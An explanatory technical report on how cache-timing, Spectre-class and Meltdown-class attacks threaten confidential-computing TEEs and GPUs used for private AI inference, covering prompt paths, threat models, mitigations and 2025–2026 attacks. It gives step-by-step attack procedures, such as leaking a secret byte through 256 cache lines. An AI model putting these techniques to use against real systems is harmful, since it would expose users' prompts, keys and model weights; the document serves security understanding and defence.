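# Transient-execution and microarchitectural side-channel attacks on confidential AI systems and shared GPUs

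## What do trusted execution environments protect in an AI system, and from whom?

Confidential computing lets a customer run software on somebody else's computer while keeping the data secret from that computer's owner. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Cloud companies have long encrypted data on disk and on the network, but an ordinary server has to hold a prompt in memory as plain text to compute on it, and an administrator with enough access can read it there. TEEs at least partly prevent this. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, calls the technology significant defence in depth but notes that it has known vulnerabilities and no security certifications.

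Several of the largest technology companies now run language models inside TEEs and promise that nobody, themselves included, can read what users type. But protected and unprotected software still share internal parts of the processors and GPUs, such as caches, predictors and buffers. These parts belong to the microarchitecture, the inner workings that affect a chip's speed but not the documented results of a program, and they leak data through side channels. A side channel is an indirect signal, such as timing, from which an observer infers data it is not allowed to read. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, added a second source of leaks called transient execution, in which a processor does work ahead of time and then cancels it, but leaves traces in caches and buffers.

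### The path of one prompt

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how a user's phone sends a request, such as one for a summary of unread messages. The phone first obtains anonymous credentials, which prove that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp client without revealing whose. It then connects through a third-party relay that hides its network address from Meta. Finally, it agrees on encryption keys with a single server, so that every load balancer in between handles only ciphertext. That server is a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), a whole virtual machine that the processor protects as a TEE.

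Inside the confidential VM, software decrypts the request, and the messages exist as plain text for the first time since they left the phone.

Next, a tokenizer converts the text into numbers the language model can process. It cuts the text into short pieces, or tokens, and looks up each one's number in a fixed vocabulary. In the usual lookup method, described by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues in *TDXRay*, a hash function turns the piece of text into a bucket number, and the program checks that bucket's entries one by one until it finds a match. The processor therefore reads different memory addresses for different words. Tokenization typically runs on the CPU, even when the model runs on a GPU.

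The CPU then sends the token numbers to the GPU over PCIe, the bus that connects them. In Meta's system, the GPU driver and the GPU encrypt this traffic. The model's weights, its learned numbers, also have to reach the GPU, but only when the server loads the model.

The GPU processes the request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. Each layer stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for later tokens. Prefill ends by producing the first token of the reply. Decode then produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Each step reads the weights and the KV cache, adds an entry for the newest token, and produces the next one. In this basic scheme, a reply of *m* tokens takes one prefill and *m* − 1 decode steps. The number of steps therefore indicates the length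 of the reply, and the duration of prefill indicates the length of the prompt, however well the hardware encrypts the contents. The CPU then converts the output tokens to text, encrypts it and sends it to the phone.

| Stage | What is secret | Hardware in common with other software |
|---|---|---|
| Network decryption | Prompt, session keys | CPU cores, caches, memory controller |
| Tokenization | Prompt, token numbers | CPU cores, caches, memory controller |
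| Transfer to the GPU | Token numbers; weights at loading time | PCIe bus, host memory that holds the encrypted data on the way |
| Prefill | Prompt, KV cache, weights | GPU compute units, L2 cache and device memory, where several users share the GPU |
| Decode | Output, KV cache, weights | The GPU parts used in prefill, plus the CPU that launches each step |
| Reply | Output, session keys | CPU cores, caches, network |

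Prompts and outputs belong to the user, and weights belong to the model's developer. In WhatsApp's case, unusually, Meta supplies both the model and the machines, so the TEEs don't need to hide the weights from the operator. A company that runs a proprietary model on a rented GPU does need to hide them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) also counts the system prompt and the conversation history as secrets, since an AI agent carries both from step to step.

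### Three designs for keeping the host out

The host is the hypervisor and other software the cloud operator uses to run virtual machines. Confidential computing treats the host as untrusted, and the three CPU designs relevant here differ in how much they isolate from it.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single part of a program, called an enclave. The programmer has to split the application into trusted and untrusted halves, which is manageable for a small program that guards encryption keys but very laborious for a language-model server. Intel's later Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual machine (VM), so existing server software can run inside it. Forough and colleagues point out that this enlarges the trusted computing base, which is the hardware, firmware and software that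 must work correctly for the protection to hold. A confidential VM adds an entire guest operating system to it.

Both VM designs encrypt memory. Meta describes how AMD's on-chip security processor generates a separate AES key for each VM and passes it to the memory controller over a channel that the hypervisor cannot read. The encryption depends on the physical address, which stops an attacker from moving an encrypted block elsewhere. TDX also gives each VM its own key, which is identified by the upper bits of the physical address. According to Hornetz and colleagues, if the host tries to read a page of private memory, the memory controller returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. A write from the host succeeds but causes an integrity violation when the VM next uses that memory.

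This encryption applies when data leaves the chip. Data in the caches and registers is unencrypted, and only access checks protect it. Most attacks in this field operate in these caches and registers.

Encryption alone would also leave the host free to rearrange memory. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory, usually 4 kilobytes at a time. A virtual machine (VM) needs two translations. Its own operating system controls the first. The second determines which physical memory the VM gets, and on an ordinary server the hypervisor fully controls it. A malicious hypervisor could therefore swap two encrypted pages, or restore an old one, without breaking the encryption. SEV-SNP leaves the second table with the hypervisor but adds a Reverse Map Table, which records which VM owns each physical page, and the processor checks every translation against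 it. Under TDX, the host can only request changes to the second table, and the TDX Module, a small program signed by Intel, makes them. Under SGX, the operating system keeps control of its page tables. In all three designs, the host can still make a page temporarily unavailable, because it must be able to do so to manage memory.

These protections help users only if they can tell a genuine TEE from an ordinary server. Attestation lets them do this by having the hardware sign a report identifying the software and firmware that the TEE is running. In Meta's system, AMD's security processor computes a hash of the VM's firmware, operating-system kernel and boot files at start-up. When a phone connects, it sends a random number. The VM creates a fresh key pair, and the security processor signs a report containing the start-up hash, the versions of the chip's firmware and microcode, and further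 hashes that cover the new public key and the phone's random number. The signing key is unique to the chip, and a chain of certificates links it to AMD. The phone checks the signature, rejects old firmware versions, and verifies that the software appears in a public log that Cloudflare keeps. The VM checks a similar report from the GPU before sending it data. Many fixes for transient-execution attacks arrive as microcode updates, and the version check lets a client require them.

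Attestation identifies the code running in a TEE but does not show that the code is secure. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside the TEEs of NEAR AI, a provider of private inference, without needing a side channel. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) traces the break-in to an administrative route in the model-serving software that lacked a password, combined with a bug in NEAR AI's own proxy. Volunteer reviewers had flagged the missing password in August. The attacker who breached another provider, Phala, did not need a side channel either, because the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE.

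### The co-tenant and the host

A co-tenant is another customer, without special privileges, whose work runs on the same physical hardware. It controls only its own programs, but it can choose which memory they access, time them precisely, and keep renting machines to try to share hardware with a particular victim. It cannot pause the victim, look up the victim's physical addresses, or choose which core the victim uses.

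Hornetz and colleagues assume a malicious or compromised host with full control of the hypervisor. This attacker schedules the confidential VM, manages its memory and can find where each of its pages lies in physical memory, but cannot read the VM's memory or registers. The attacker can run a spying program on the victim's own core, move other work off the machine to reduce noise, and interrupt the victim at a chosen moment. The operator can also open a customer account and submit prompts. The *TDXRay* attack begins with prompts that the attacker writes to learn where the tokenizer stores each word.

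The adversaries listed in Meta's paper include insiders with access to its infrastructure, component suppliers, and malicious users of the service who target other users. Meta also acknowledges in the paper that the memory of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and the NVLink connections between GPUs of that generation are not encrypted, so someone with probes and physical access might intercept data there. Such physical attacks are separate from the software attacks described here.

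Attacks by the host and attacks by a co-tenant should be judged by different standards. The host of an ordinary cloud server can already read its customers' memory, so an attack that requires the host's powers adds no risk for them. The same attack breaks the extra protection that confidential computing promises, because a TEE should exclude the host. A leak to a co-tenant threatens everyone who rents shared hardware, but it is harder to exploit because a co-tenant has far less control than the host.

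### How caches give away addresses

Main memory is slow compared with the processor. On the Intel servers that Hornetz and colleagues tested, a fetch from memory took about 350 ticks of the processor's clock counter. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that keeps recently used data. A read from the nearest cache (L1) takes around five cycles. A read is called a hit if the data is in the cache and a miss if the processor has to fetch it from further away. Any program can tell hits from misses by timing its own reads.

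Caches store memory in 64-byte lines. Each CPU core has its own L1 cache and usually its own L2, while many cores share a larger last-level cache. Two programs can also share an L1 cache through simultaneous multithreading (SMT), in which two threads run on one core at once and share its internal parts.

The address of a cache line assigns it to one set, a group with a fixed number of places. An L1 cache of 48 kilobytes with 64-byte lines and 12 places per set has 48 × 1,024 / (64 × 12) = 64 sets, and the line at address *a* belongs to set ⌊*a* / 64⌋ mod 64. Lines at addresses 4,096 bytes apart therefore compete for places in the same set. When a set is full, a new line pushes out an old one. Last-level caches use more complicated formulas, but each line still has a limited number of possible places.

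Two classic techniques use this to spy on a victim. Flush+Reload requires memory that the attacker and victim share, such as a software library that the operating system stores once for all programs. The attacker removes a chosen line from the cache, waits, then times how long it takes to read the line again. A fast read means that the victim used the line in the meantime, so the attack is precise to a single line. The plain form of this attack does not work on a confidential VM's private memory, because an outsider has no readable copy of it. Flush+Reload remains important for transient execution, where an attack can encode a stolen byte by touching one of 256 lines and then test which of them has become fast to read.

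Prime+Probe works even when the attacker and victim share no memory. The attacker fills a cache set with its own lines, waits, and reads them again. If every read is fast, the victim did not use that set, while a slow read means something evicted one of the attacker's lines. The attacker learns only which set was used, not which line, and any other program that uses the same set adds noise. Still, Hornetz and colleagues recount that researchers have demonstrated the method against both AMD SEV and Intel TDX.

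Both techniques reveal which memory addresses the victim used, not the data itself, so they leak a secret only where the addresses depend on it. Multiplying a prompt's numbers by a fixed matrix of weights normally reads the same addresses whatever the prompt contains, but looking up words in a tokenizer's vocabulary reads different addresses for different prompts. Programmers call code data-oblivious if its memory accesses and timing look the same whatever the secret data, and ordinary tokenizers are far from data-oblivious.

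### What a GPU adds

A GPU consists of many compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and each can run many threads at once. Each compute unit has its own L1 cache, and all of them share an L2 cache. The device memory behind the L2 cache holds the weights and the KV cache. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) lists 256 kilobytes of L1, 50 megabytes of L2 and 80 gigabytes of device memory for the H100. Cache hits and misses differ in speed on a GPU as they do on a CPU, so the logic of Prime+Probe applies to both.

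A program on the CPU launches GPU kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU, and the GPU spreads each kernel's threads over its compute units. One decode step can take hundreds of launches, one after another, for the multiplications and smaller operations in each layer. The order and duration of these kernels depend on the model's structure and the amount of text.

Cloud operators can split a GPU between customers in several ways, and the method determines what a co-tenant can reach. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs several programs on the GPU at once, but Wang and Oswald consider it unsuitable for customers who do not trust each other because it does not properly separate their memory. Virtual GPUs give each customer a separate address space. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) goes further and splits the chip into instances with their own compute units, cache slices and memory. GPU confidential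 computing (GPU-CC) extends a confidential VM's protection to the GPU by blocking the host's access to the GPU's memory and encrypting the traffic on the bus.

### Confidential AI services in 2026

WhatsApp's Private Processing combines SEV-SNP with H100 GPUs, and Meta promises that sharing messages with it does not make them available to "Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else". Meta states one exception, for questions that call for a web search. The model then writes up to five queries of at most 100 characters each and sends them unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass them to a search engine without the user's identity. Users can switch this off. The security firm NCC Group (2025) audited the message-summary feature and found that its guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware, technologies with "imperfect track records".

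Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) similarly promises that only the user, and not even Google, can access the data in requests to its Gemini models. Google uses SEV-SNP for the CPU side but runs the models on TPUs, its own AI chips, on a platform it describes as offering protection comparable to a typical TEE. At launch, outsiders could verify less than with WhatsApp. They could consult an external audit and a public list of software fingerprints, but Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence.

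Apple opened its Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on chips it designed. In June 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel CPUs with TDX and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple commits to the same requirements as before, including that the service keeps no user data after a request and that no administrator can get into a running system. Apple expected to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

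Smaller and newer offerings are multiplying. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that the Canadian company Cohere assures Model Vault customers that neither it nor the cloud provider can see their data. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a few customers on 25 November 2026. According to a product page cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), the service isolates customer data while the model runs. Businesses can also build their own service on Google Cloud, which rents out machines that pair AMD's memory encryption with Blackwell GPUs.

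The operators differ most in how they handle side channels, many of which the chip makers exclude from their security guarantees. Meta notes that AMD regards Prime+Probe as out of scope for SEV-SNP, and points to compensating controls and to software that is immune by design. Apple states that it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" against attackers with privileged access outside the VM. It requires that the host's software also be open to outside inspection and closed to administrators. This is sensible because an attacker on the host has to run spying code somewhere on the machine. However, it does not remove the leak, and it protects users only as long as nobody gets unapproved code onto the host.

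## How do Spectre-class attacks leak data through cancelled instructions?

Cache timing alone threatens only code that uses secrets to choose memory addresses, such as a tokenizer. Spectre-class attacks threaten much more code because they make the processor mispredict what a program will do next and briefly run the program's own instructions in a way its author did not anticipate. If those instructions read a secret and use it to choose an address, they leave a trace of the secret in the cache that remains after the processor cancels them.

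### Work done ahead of time

A processor core that ran instructions one after another would spend much of its time waiting for memory. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes two techniques that avoid this. One is out-of-order execution, in which the core starts any instruction whose inputs are ready, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. The core holds finished results in a queue called the reorder buffer and makes them official, or retires them, in the program's original order.

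A branch is a point where a program can continue along more than one path. The correct path may depend on a value that is still coming from memory. In speculative execution, the core doesn't wait for the value. It predicts the path, saves a copy of its registers and continues along that path. If the prediction was right, the core keeps the work. Otherwise it discards the work, restores the saved registers and restarts on the correct path. Work that the core cancels, for this or any other reason, is called transient execution.

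Cancelling an instruction restores everything that determines the program's results. The registers get their old values back, and the core throws away any writes it has not yet sent to memory. But if a cancelled instruction read from memory, the line it fetched stays in the cache. Chip designers had little reason to remove it, since a cache holds only copies of memory and an extra copy cannot change a result. Until 2018 the industry assumed such leftovers did not matter for security.

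### One secret byte and 256 cache lines

Kocher and colleagues illustrate the attack with a function that receives a number *x* from an untrusted source. The function checks that *x* is smaller than the length of an array. If so, it reads entry *x* of the array, multiplies that entry by 256, and reads a second table at the resulting position. The 256 possible positions in this 65,536-byte table lie 256 bytes apart, so each possible byte value leads to a different cache line.

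Suppose the array has 16 one-byte entries and a secret byte lies 1,000 bytes after the array's start. The secret is 83, the code for a capital S.

1. The attacker calls the function several times with valid values of *x*. The check succeeds each time, and the branch predictor comes to expect success.
2. The attacker pushes the table and the array's length out of the cache.
3. The attacker calls the function with *x* = 1,000. The core needs the array's length for the check and has to fetch it from main memory. Meanwhile it predicts success, reads position 1,000 and gets 83.
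4. The core multiplies 83 by 256 and reads the table at position 21,248, which brings that line into the cache.
5. The array's length arrives. Since 1,000 is not smaller than 16, the core cancels both reads, and the function returns as though it had rejected the request immediately.
6. The attacker times one read at each of the table's 256 positions.

With illustrative latencies, the measurements might look like this:

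| Byte value | 0 | 1 | … | 82 | 83 | 84 | … | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read time in cycles (illustrative) | 347 | 352 | … | 344 | 62 | 350 | … | 349 |

Only the read for 83 is fast, so the secret byte was 83. Calling the function with *x* = 1,001 gives the next byte, and the attacker can continue this way through all the memory that the victim's process can read. The measurements are noisy because other programs evict cache lines and the processor prefetches some lines, so attackers repeat the procedure and take the most frequent answer. The attack also requires the read from the table to start before the array's length arrives.

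The last step is Flush+Reload or a close relative, or Prime+Probe if the attacker cannot read the table. *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (Xiong, 2020) divides every attack of this kind into transient execution and a covert channel, which is a side channel whose sender and receiver cooperate. Here the victim's code is an unwitting sender. The cache is only one possible channel. Kocher and colleagues mention that the cancelled instructions could also keep the core's arithmetic units busy and measurably slow another program, so a defence that covers only the cache leaves other channels open.

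Every read in the example is permitted, because the function is allowed to read all of its own process's memory, whereas in Meltdown a forbidden read transiently succeeds. Operating systems stopped Meltdown by removing the kernel's memory from the page tables of ordinary programs, but this doesn't protect against Spectre. Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre on Intel, AMD and Arm-based processors, and wrote a JavaScript program that read the memory of the browser running it.

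### Four kinds of misprediction

*A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) traces transient execution to either a misprediction, as in Spectre, or an exception, as in Meltdown. It then groups Spectre attacks by which predictor mispredicts.

In Variant 1, the attacker misleads the predictor for conditional branches, as in the worked example. This works only if the victim's code already contains a suitable check followed by suitable reads. No hardware fix exists, because a processor that never ran ahead of a condition would be very slow, so programmers have to find the dangerous checks and protect them one at a time.

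Variant 2 exploits indirect branches, which jump to an address that the program computes or reads from memory. A server does this, for instance, when it picks one of several functions to handle a request. The core looks up the likely destination in the branch target buffer (BTB), a table of recent branches and their destinations. An attacker can fill in that table by running its own branches. The victim then transiently jumps to an address the attacker chose, usually that of a gadget, a short run of existing instructions that reads a secret and accesses a cache line that depends on it.

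This works between separate programs because the BTB identifies a branch by only part of its address, so a branch in the attacker's program can share an entry with one in the victim's. On the Intel processors that Kocher and colleagues tested, the two branches only had to match in the lowest 20 bits of their addresses. Variant 2 is also more flexible than variant 1, since the gadget can be anywhere in the victim's code and need not be related to the mispredicted branch.

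Function returns are also indirect branches, but engineers at Oracle explain that the processor has a separate predictor for them. This predictor keeps a short stack of the addresses to which recent calls should return. An attacker who makes that stack differ from the program's real one can cause the processor to continue speculatively at the wrong address after a return. *Automatic Detection of Speculative Execution Combinations* (2022) cites two research groups that developed attacks using this predictor's stack.

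The fourth kind, speculative store bypass, involves no branch. When a program writes a value and soon reads it back, the core can take the value from the waiting write, which is called store-to-load forwarding. But the core may reach the read before the earlier write's address has been computed. If it wrongly predicts that the two addresses differ, the read returns the old value that the write should have replaced. Jann Horn of Google reported this variant in 2018.

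An attacker can also vary who trains each predictor and from which address. Canella and colleagues found four such strategies that nobody had investigated, and concluded that most defences of the time, including those already in use, could not stop every variant.

### When the victim is a TEE

Memory encryption does not help against Spectre. The victim's own instructions read the secret, so the processor decrypts it for them as usual, and every access check passes.

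A malicious host controls the machine, so it can also train the predictors on the core where the TEE is about to run, push chosen data out of the cache to give instructions more time to run before they are cancelled, and restart the victim as often as it likes. It supplies many of the victim's inputs too. In its security specification for Linux guests under TDX, Intel warns that the host can steer a variant 1 gadget in the guest's kernel through emulated device registers, shared memory and replies to the guest's requests. Intel advises developers to shrink this interface and audit the code that remains.

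Getting the data out is somewhat harder. An SGX enclave can read the memory of the ordinary program that contains it, so an attacker can place the 256-line table there and use Flush+Reload. For Flush+Reload to work against a confidential VM, the gadget would have to access one of the pages that the VM shares with the host for input and output. Otherwise, the attacker would have to fall back on Prime+Probe.

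*SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) demonstrates a variant 2 attack on SGX. The researchers worked out how to plant a destination for an enclave's indirect branch, how to give the enclave time to reach the secret before the processor corrected the misprediction, and how to search programs automatically for gadgets. They could read an enclave's memory and registers that the processor uses only in enclave mode. The attack worked against arbitrary enclave programs built with Intel's development kit, so a program could be vulnerable without any particular mistake by its developer.

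They also extracted Intel's seal keys and attestation keys from enclaves. A seal key encrypts what an enclave stores on disk, and an attestation key signs its attestation reports. Stealing an attestation key is worse than leaking any one program's data, because the thief can sign a report for an enclave that does not exist, and users who trust the report may send the thief their secrets.

The TDX Module is also a possible victim, since it handles every confidential VM on the machine. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* that a variant 1 gadget in the module could leak a guest's memory. There is also more code to search for such gadgets, since version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to version 1.0, although about 8,000 of those only define data and tables.

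### Keeping the host's training away from the guest

Chip makers mostly defend against variant 2 by isolating the branch predictors. *Training Solo*, by Wiebing and Giuffrida, describes the two main methods. The first, the Indirect Branch Prediction Barrier (IBPB), is a command that flushes predictions for indirect branches. Operating systems typically use it when a core switches from one process or VM to another. The second separates predictions by privilege, so that code in a more privileged mode does not follow destinations trained in a less privileged one. Intel calls its version eIBRS, and AMD calls its version Automatic IBRS. Both run all the time, whereas IBPB acts only when software issues it.

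Separation by privilege protects an operating system from its programs and a hypervisor from its guests. Confidential computing must instead protect guests from the hypervisor, which is the attacker and has the higher privilege. It also cannot rely on the hypervisor to do the flushing, because the hypervisor could skip it.

TDX makes the TDX Module responsible for clearing old branch predictions, which it can do by issuing an IBPB when it switches between confidential VMs. AMD builds the protection into the processor, but the guest must turn it on. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP lists increased protection against side channels among its "optional security enhancements". One option flushes the old predictions every time the guest starts running. Phillips (2026), in the Linux patch *KVM: SEV: Add support for IBPB-on-Entry*, states that AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors are the first to support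 it.

According to Phillips, an older option called BTB Isolation exists on all hardware that supports SEV-SNP. The processor tracks each guest's entries in the branch target buffer and can flush the buffer when it finds entries from outside. An earlier version of the patch recommends that the hypervisor restrict its own speculation with the older IBRS setting to keep these flushes from slowing the machine too much. Automatic IBRS cannot replace the older setting because it behaves differently when SEV-SNP is active.

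Software support lagged behind the hardware. A version of the series that Phillips posted in February 2026 included a change that Linux guests needed before they could use IBPB-on-Entry. In April the developers were still revising the third version, which combined both protections, and were holding back the matching changes to QEMU, which many hosts use to emulate a VM's devices. A customer could therefore have rented an SEV-SNP machine with suitable hardware that year without getting either protection.

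Isolation has also had flaws. Intel acknowledges in its guidance on Branch History Injection that eIBRS separates the predictor's entries between modes but, on many processors, not the record of recent branches that helps choose among them. An unprivileged program could therefore still influence the kernel's predictions. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) describes a microcode bug on Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove cores that left some predictions for function returns in place after an IBPB. Intel fixed it with a microcode update. The demonstration attacked an ordinary process, but Intel also uses these cores in servers that support TDX, so clients of a confidential VM there have good reason to require recent microcode.

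### Branch Privilege Injection, Training Solo, VMScape and Branch Target Reuse

Four more attacks from 2025 and 2026 bypass this isolation. Their demonstrated leaks all come from ordinary kernels, hypervisors and host programs rather than confidential VMs, but some of the flaws affect mechanisms that confidential VMs rely on.

In *Branch Privilege Injection*, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025) report a race condition in Intel's branch predictors. The processor labels each prediction with the privilege level of the code that trained it, but updates the predictor after a delay. If a program runs a branch and enters the kernel before the update arrives, the predictor labels the program's prediction with the kernel's privilege level. Cooper (2025) explains in *Xen Security Notice 3 (CVE-2024-45332) Intel Branch Privilege Injection* that the attacker can use the mislabelled prediction for a traditional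 variant 2 attack.

Rüegge and colleagues built a complete exploit that let an ordinary program read the memory of an up-to-date Linux kernel. They found similar races between guest and hypervisor and across the indirect branch predictor barrier (IBPB). The race across the IBPB matters most for confidential computing because TDX and SEV-SNP both use the barrier to keep outside predictions from affecting a guest. Techzine reports that Intel has released a microcode update.

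All these defences rest on the assumption that an attacker has to train the predictor with its own code. In *Training Solo*, presented in May 2025, Wiebing and Giuffrida instead got the Linux kernel to train the predictor. Linux lets ordinary users install small filter programs that the kernel then runs, for example to restrict which system calls a program may make. The attacker can choose a filter that makes the kernel execute a particular sequence of branches. Even perfect isolation between user and kernel cannot prevent this, because the training and the misprediction both happen inside the kernel.

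Researchers describe three forms of the attack. The first builds up a misleading record of recent branches. The second relies on two indirect branches in the kernel that share a predictor entry. The researchers counted 898 potentially exploitable gadgets for this form but built no complete exploit. The third uses a hardware flaw that Intel calls Indirect Target Selection, which also lets direct branches train the predictor for indirect ones. This flaw and a related one on Intel's Lion Cove cores make the IBPB ineffective, and on some processors Indirect Target Selection also lets a guest attack the hypervisor.

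VUSec's *Training Solo* page lists second- and third-generation Xeons as the affected server chips. Intel introduced TDX with the fourth generation, so this flaw does not affect TDX, although third-generation Xeons do run SGX enclaves. The attack through the branch record, by contrast, affects all Intel processors with eIBRS. Wiebing and Giuffrida left AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 out of their further analysis because Automatic IBRS stopped those chips from speculating past the kernel's indirect branches. But Linux does not enable Automatic IBRS on hosts that run SEV-SNP, so that result does not apply to them.

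VMScape, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, lets a guest virtual machine read data from its host. According to the abstract reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering (2025), a malicious guest could influence indirect branches in the host's ordinary programs, which were less well isolated than the hypervisor's kernel. The guest read the memory of QEMU, including disk encryption keys. This is a serious breach on an ordinary server, but QEMU cannot read a confidential VM's private memory, so the same leak would expose only what the VM's owner had entrusted to the host. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* also reports that AMD's SEV gives additional protection. The researchers' fix flushes the branch predictor at selected moments. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing mitigations suffice on its processors and that Linux now applies them.

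The newest of the four, VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (29 September 2026), targets just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs. The attacker makes the compiler place code at a chosen address and trains an indirect branch to jump there, then gets the compiler to replace that code with different code in the same memory. The processor detects that the code has changed but may keep the old prediction. If it does, the next time the branch runs, the processor transiently jumps to the old entry point, which may now lie in the middle of the new code, past a safety check or halfway through an instruction.

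VUSec's exploits use the compiler for the same Linux filter programs. They read the administrator's password hash from kernel-managed memory on Intel processors, which OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports took three to five minutes on Ubuntu 24.04 in its default configuration. VUSec built only a proof of concept against Firefox. In Oracle's GraalVM, which runs untrusted programs in a sandbox, the compiler's activity wiped the predictions before the researchers could use them. Linux now flushes the predictor on all cores when it reuses memory where an earlier filter ran, and Oracle has deployed its own mitigation.

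| Attack | Boundary crossed | Affected processors | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch Privilege Injection | User program to Linux kernel | Intel from the 9th generation, possibly the 7th | 5.6 KiB/s on Raptor Cove |
| Training Solo, through the branch record | User program to Linux kernel | All Intel with eIBRS; some Arm | 1.7 KB/s on Lunar Lake |
| Training Solo, through Indirect Target Selection | User program to Linux kernel; guest to hypervisor | Intel Core 9th–11th and Xeon 2nd–3rd generation | 17 KB/s from the kernel; 8.5 KB/s from the hypervisor |
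| VMScape | Guest to QEMU on the host | AMD Zen 1–5; Intel Coffee Lake | 32 B/s on Zen 4 |
| Branch Target Reuse | User program to Linux kernel | Intel, AMD and Arm, according to Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* | 8 B/s on Intel |

If such an attack were to reach an AI service's confidential VM, leaking a 32-byte session key at 8 bytes per second would take about four seconds. A 2,000-character prompt would take about four minutes, provided that the attacker knew where to look and the prompt stayed in memory that long. Eight gigabytes of model weights would take more than 30 years at that rate, and over five days even at 17 kilobytes per second. Keys are the obvious target because they are small and can decrypt everything sent over the connection.

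Training Solo and Branch Target Reuse could also matter inside a confidential VM without any help from the host. The VM usually runs an ordinary Linux kernel, and the hardware does not protect that kernel from programs in the same VM. A service that lets users or AI agents run their own code there therefore has to patch its guest kernel like any other shared server. Spectre attacks have also leaked data between customers on a real cloud platform, not just on test machines with contrived victims. Jungco (2026), in *Remote Spectre Attack Leaks Cloudflare Worker JWT*, reports that researchers used a remote Spectre attack to steal a login token from one program on Cloudflare's Workers platform through another on the same hardware. Workers does not use TEEs, and Cloudflare says it has since mitigated the technique.

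## How do Meltdown-class and data sampling attacks read protected data?

In a Meltdown-class attack, the attacker's program tries to load data it is not permitted to read, and a vulnerable processor briefly supplies the real data before it stops the load. In that interval, the attacker's next instructions can encode the data in the cache. Unlike a Spectre attack, this does not need the victim's own code to read a secret and then use it to choose an address, so careful programming on the victim's side gives no protection.

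Most of the attacks below date from 2018 to 2023, and newer chips contain fixes. They target Intel processors, although *SKYFALL* has since sampled data from confidential VMs on AMD chips. They still matter because they repeatedly broke SGX and because researchers kept finding buffers that earlier fixes had missed.

### Meltdown and the late exception

Until 2018, an ordinary program's page table usually covered the kernel's memory too, which made switching into the kernel fast. The processor used a permission bit on each kernel page to block loads from ordinary programs. According to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), the kernel's part of the table typically covered all physical memory. Anyone who bypassed the permission check could therefore read all of the machine's memory, including other programs' data.

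Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, got past it on Intel processors going back to at least 2010. The core checks the permission bit while it fetches the data, but raises the exception only when the load retires. The attack uses that delay:

1. The attacker's program loads one byte from a kernel address. The core fetches the byte and notes that the load is forbidden.
2. The instructions after the load start as soon as the byte arrives. They multiply it by 4,096 and read the attacker's own table at that position.
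3. The load retires. The core raises the exception and cancels the later instructions, but one line of the table stays in the cache, and Flush+Reload reveals which.

The table positions are 4,096 bytes apart, rather than 256 as in the Spectre example, because the prefetcher does not cross page boundaries and so cannot cause false hits. The exception would normally end the program, but the program can catch it or place the load on a mispredicted path so that the exception never takes effect. Sometimes the core clears the register before the table read starts, so the attacker gets a zero and the program tries again.

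Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second. At that rate, reading eight gigabytes of model weights would take about four and a half hours, compared with more than five days for the fastest of the recent Spectre attacks. The remedy was KAISER, which removes the kernel from ordinary page tables. Researchers had already developed it to stop programs from finding out where the kernel lies in memory.

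Meltdown could not read SGX enclaves. When outside code loads from enclave memory, the processor returns a dummy value without raising an exception, so no real data reaches later instructions.

### Foreshadow and the stolen attestation keys

*Foreshadow*, published by Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues in August 2018, described a way around the dummy value. Intel calls the underlying flaw L1 Terminal Fault. Each page-table entry has a bit that records whether the page is present in memory. The operating system clears this bit when, for example, it moves the page to disk. A load from a page marked absent should go no further, but on vulnerable processors the core transiently continued with the physical address left in the entry. If the L1 cache held data from that address, the core passed it on without the checks that normally follow, including the check that the load comes from inside the enclave.

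Under SGX, the operating system controls the page tables, so a malicious operating system could mark an enclave's pages absent at any time. Memory encryption did not prevent the attack because the L1 cache holds unencrypted data. The attack did not depend on any particular enclave code, and it did not always require operating system privileges.

The flaw also affected ordinary clouds. A guest operating system writes its own page tables, so it could put any physical address into an entry marked not present. The core then skipped the second address translation, which should have confined the guest to its own memory. In a later summary, Piessens, Silberstein and colleagues confirm that a VM could read the memory of other VMs or the hypervisor. A co-tenant could therefore use Foreshadow if the victim's data was in the L1 cache of a core they shared.

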